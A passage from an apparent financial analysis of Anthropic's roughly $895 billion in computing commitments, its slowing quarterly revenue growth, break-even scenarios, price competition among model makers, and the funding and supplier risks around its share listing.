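| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, Parekh | All computing partners, October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchases and leases, including deals signed after September 30 |

About $213.8 billion of the largest total depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build, or comes with a right to cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Amended*. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building. Without the $213.8 billion, the total is about $682 billion.

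It also leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that don't fix a dollar amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Including that would bring the bill to more than $1 trillion.

Scherer argues that the payments Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the machines are effectively debts. This is fair, although Anthropic can use the machines in return.

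### When the money is due

If Anthropic paid the $895.4 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio, it would need about $187 billion of revenue a year. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion.

The actual payments are very uneven. EconoTimes reports that about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the first twelve months, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. This works out at about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that.

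Anthropic also doesn't have to repeat the second quarter's ratio to break even, because it made a profit that quarter. In the third quarter, costs other than computing and the charge for matching donations took a third of revenue. If that share stays the same, Anthropic breaks even when computing takes the other two-thirds.

| Period | Committed spending a year | Revenue needed at 48 cents of computing per dollar | Revenue needed to break even |
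|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over ten years | $90 billion | $187 billion | $134 billion |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion | $145 billion | $105 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116 billion | $242 billion | $174 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | $62 billion | $45 billion |

The even spread makes the next twelve months look harder than they are and the following three years look easier than they are. The low figure for the 2030s isn't very reassuring, since Anthropic will presumably have to order newer machines by then.

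The $69.8 billion is probably too low for a year in which Anthropic keeps growing. Cape Fear Advisors puts $45.8 billion of it under long-term contracts and $4.3 billion under conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is roughly what SpaceX would charge for six months at its full rate of $3.1 billion a month, so Anthropic seems to have counted SpaceX's charges only up to the first dates when either side can end the deal. Keeping SpaceX's machines until September would add up to $17 billion and raise the break-even revenue to about $131 billion.

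### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic can reach $105 billion in revenue over the next four quarters if its revenue grows about 18% a quarter. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, the first time on record that a quarter added less than the one before.

Anthropic blames lower prices for a small part of this. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, Nolan reports. With the same use but without those cuts and discounts, revenue would have grown by about 52%, still far below 144%.

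Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mostly on Anthropic's models and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If the models are the cause, Anthropic can fix the problem with a better one, but customers who switch that quickly are a bad sign for a company with bills running into the 2040s.

Customers who broke Anthropic's rules make the growth rate harder to interpret. They brought in roughly $2 billion over the first nine months of the year, and Anthropic hasn't said in which quarters. Revenue from everyone else grew by 77% in the third quarter if all of that $2 billion came in the second, but by only 29% if it all came in the third. The actual rate is presumably somewhere in between.

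Williams raises the worst possibility for Anthropic, that demand for Claude Code and its other products is close to saturation. In October, the businesses in Ramp's data barely raised their AI spending, but Sacra's estimates imply that Anthropic's run rate was growing by about 22% a quarter.

Cape Fear Advisors calculated two revenue paths for the year to September 2027. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it totals $193.6 billion. If the growth rate keeps falling to about a third of its previous value each quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters, revenue totals $81.7 billion. The table adds Sacra's rate and a version of the slow path with all prices halved. Its figures are based on other costs taking a third of revenue before any price cut.

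| Year to September 2027, $ billion | Revenue | Other costs | Committed computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% growth a quarter | 194 | 65 | 70 | +59 |
| 22% growth a quarter | 116 | 39 | 70 | +7 |
| Growth keeps shrinking | 82 | 27 | 70 | –15 |
| Growth keeps shrinking and prices halve | 41 | 27 | 70 | –56 |

The top row is too favourable, because Anthropic would need more machines than it has committed to buy. It might achieve the result in the second row, but only if it gives up the SpaceX contracts or pays for them out of faster growth.

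Anthropic could also survive the scenario in the third row for years. If its revenue then stayed flat at about $84 billion a year, it would lose about $15 billion in the first year and $60 billion a year from then until the end of 2030, or about $212 billion in all. According to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. It has since sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising another $79 billion before fees. The total of $226 billion would just about cover the losses, although shareholders would see little return on their money. If prices also halved, the money would run out in the spring of 2029.

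### What a price cut does

Anthropic's gross margin of 85% gives it a lot of room to cut prices on each token, provided that customers respond by using more. Suppose a dollar's worth of tokens costs 15 cents to serve:

| Price cut | New gross margin | Increase in use needed to earn the same gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 1.3 times as much |
| 50% | 70% | 2.4 times as much |
| 75% | 40% | 8.5 times as much |
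| 85% | 0% | Impossible |

A 50% price cut looks affordable in this table, since customers might easily double their use of an agent that costs half as much. Anthropic's serving costs may also fall, and if they halved, it would need only twice as much use to earn the same gross profit.

Anthropic as a whole has much less room to cut prices. In the third quarter its operating profit, excluding the donation charge, was about 8% of revenue, so a price cut of more than 8% would have caused a loss if customers had not bought more. To reach the $105 billion that covers next year's commitments, the company would have to sell, at today's prices, about 1.5 times as many tokens as in the third quarter, or 3.1 times as many at half price. For the $174 billion it needs in the following years, the multiples are 2.6 and 5.1.

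### Will models become interchangeable?

Scherer argues that the leading models are already hard to tell apart, so competition will prevent their makers from raising prices. Economists would go further and expect prices to fall if customers see no difference between models. Each seller can then win the others' customers by charging slightly less, which is profitable as long as the price is above the cost of serving one more request. Prices therefore fall to that cost, leaving nothing to pay for training. At that price, Anthropic's third-quarter sales, worth $68 billion a year, would bring in only about $10 billion.

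Open-weight models are the clearest example of falling prices because several companies can sell the same model. Their average price on OpenRouter fell by 70% between January and October 2026, compared with 57% for closed models, although both averages depend on which models people chose.

Competition between the leading companies has also affected prices. Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest top models have the same headline prices, and the typical FrontierCode task cost about 20% less with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may explain Anthropic's discounts. Parekh expects OpenAI to use Anthropic's published margin as a target, because competitors can now see how far they would have to cut prices to hurt Anthropic.

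The usual reply is that most buyers want the newest model and will pay more for it. The OpenRouter data support this. Closed models cost about 4.3 times as much as open-weight ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October, even though both became cheaper. If customers saw the two as interchangeable, that ratio should have fallen.

Paying more for a better model often makes sense, because the time spent checking a weaker model's failures usually costs more than the tokens. An open-weight model that matches last winter's best model doesn't help much if customers have moved on to harder tasks.

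But customers who pay for the best model will switch when a better one appears. Scherer cites a report that even Anthropic's Fable 5 had a lukewarm commercial reception in the summer, so a new model doesn't guarantee strong sales. The industry's total revenue could hold up for years while any single developer's revenue swings widely. Anthropic alone has to pay for the computing it has ordered, so these swings are more dangerous to it than a slow decline in prices that its rivals would share.

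I expect prices for routine work to fall close to cost, because cheap models can already do much of it. For difficult work, a developer with a clear lead can probably keep charging several times its costs, but only while it stays ahead.

### What the sceptics get right and wrong

According to its accounts, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on serving customers, so it is not selling every token at a loss, as some sceptics believe AI companies do. Scherer claims that developers can't cut prices without losing a lot of cash. This is wrong for a single request, but nearly right for the company as a whole, because research and other costs take up most of the gross profit.

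Growth of 47% in three months contradicts Scherer's claim that growth "slowed to a crawl" over the summer. Scherer is right, though, that growth must stay unusually fast to pay for the commitments, and that the 2026 results are unaudited and so could be corrected later. The article's figure of $96 billion for Anthropic's cash seems to leave out its short-term investments and credit line, and the article came out before the share sale.

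Zitron's best-known prediction about Anthropic is a section title, "This Is The Best Anthropic Will Ever Look". The third quarter partly supports it, because computing took a larger share of revenue and Anthropic returned to an operating loss. But the revenue left after computing costs still rose, and one quarter isn't enough to judge the prediction.

Zitron also cites the economist Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the business will soon need much more capital. This looks right, because Tully reports that Anthropic, which has rented nearly all its computers so far, now plans to buy some chips. Zitron goes further and accuses Anthropic of deliberately misleading investors. That is hard to believe, since Anthropic published the commitments he complains about, along with 94 pages of risks.

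Much of Zitron's case concerns demand. He quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who says AI has brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", citing flat profit margins and revenue per worker at most large companies. But Fortune 500 companies spent less than 0.1% of their expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Even if they got back three times what they paid, their gain would be about 0.2% of expenses, too small to show up in those measures.

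Scherer cites a study in which the share of Americans who use AI at work fell from 46% to 33% between the summers of 2025 and 2026. If that is right, it should worry companies that charge per user. It matters less for metered sales, which depend on a small number of heavy users. However, the share of businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI rose over the spring and summer.

The sceptics' claims about the contracts hold up best, because Anthropic has to grow quickly just to break even.

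### If investors or suppliers pull back

Investors hadn't pulled back by late November. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, 34% above the sale price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). This briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Buyers at that price are counting on years of growth.

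Lenders have become more cautious about the companies that build data centres. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported in October that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, was paying one percentage point more on its newest borrowing. That adds $100 million a year to the interest on a $10 billion loan. Firmus, another data centre company, withdrew a planned $5 billion share listing in Australia.

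Elon Musk wrote later that month that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centres. SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out computers, so he has an interest in saying this. That same week, four financial firms announced a $63 billion deal to provide Anthropic with computing (Bulusu, 2026, *Major US banks back $63bn facility for Anthropic’s compute usage*). So financing is still available, at least for capacity that Anthropic has promised to use.

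Anthropic's suppliers also provide part of its funding. Cape Fear Advisors reports that seven of them agreed to buy $26.0 billion of its shares at the offering price. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover the rent on chips, with interest added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic might lose access to that money after weak sales, when it would need it most.

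The effect on programmers' bills would depend on who cut spending. If investors stopped funding losses, unprofitable sellers would have to raise prices or cut costs. A tool maker with Cursor's margin in the winter of 2025–26 would have to raise a $20 plan to $24.60 just to cover the cost of delivering it. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, but it couldn't charge 2.6 times as much while Anthropic sold a similar model at the old price. It would probably cut free use and research first. Anthropic's prices already nearly cover all its costs, so the end of cheap funding would affect its expansion more than its prices.

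Losing a supplier's machines could do more immediate damage. At full delivery, SpaceX's computing will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter. Either company can give 90 days' notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March. If SpaceX did so before other machines arrived, Anthropic would have to ration Claude. Subscribers would probably face tighter limits, large customers would get smaller discounts, and some tool makers might lose their supply, as Windsurf did in 2025.

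SpaceX has a strong reason not to do this, because one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. But Anthropic may itself leave, since it says it wants to replace its expensive short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity.

A wave of bankruptcies among data centre owners could make tokens cheaper, because new owners could buy the machines at a discount and charge less rent. If they halved the rent on a server, each token it produced would cost half as much. Sellers of open-weight models could pass on the saving almost at once, which would benefit tool makers that can switch models. Anthropic would still owe the old price on its long contracts while competing with companies that paid half as much for the same computing.
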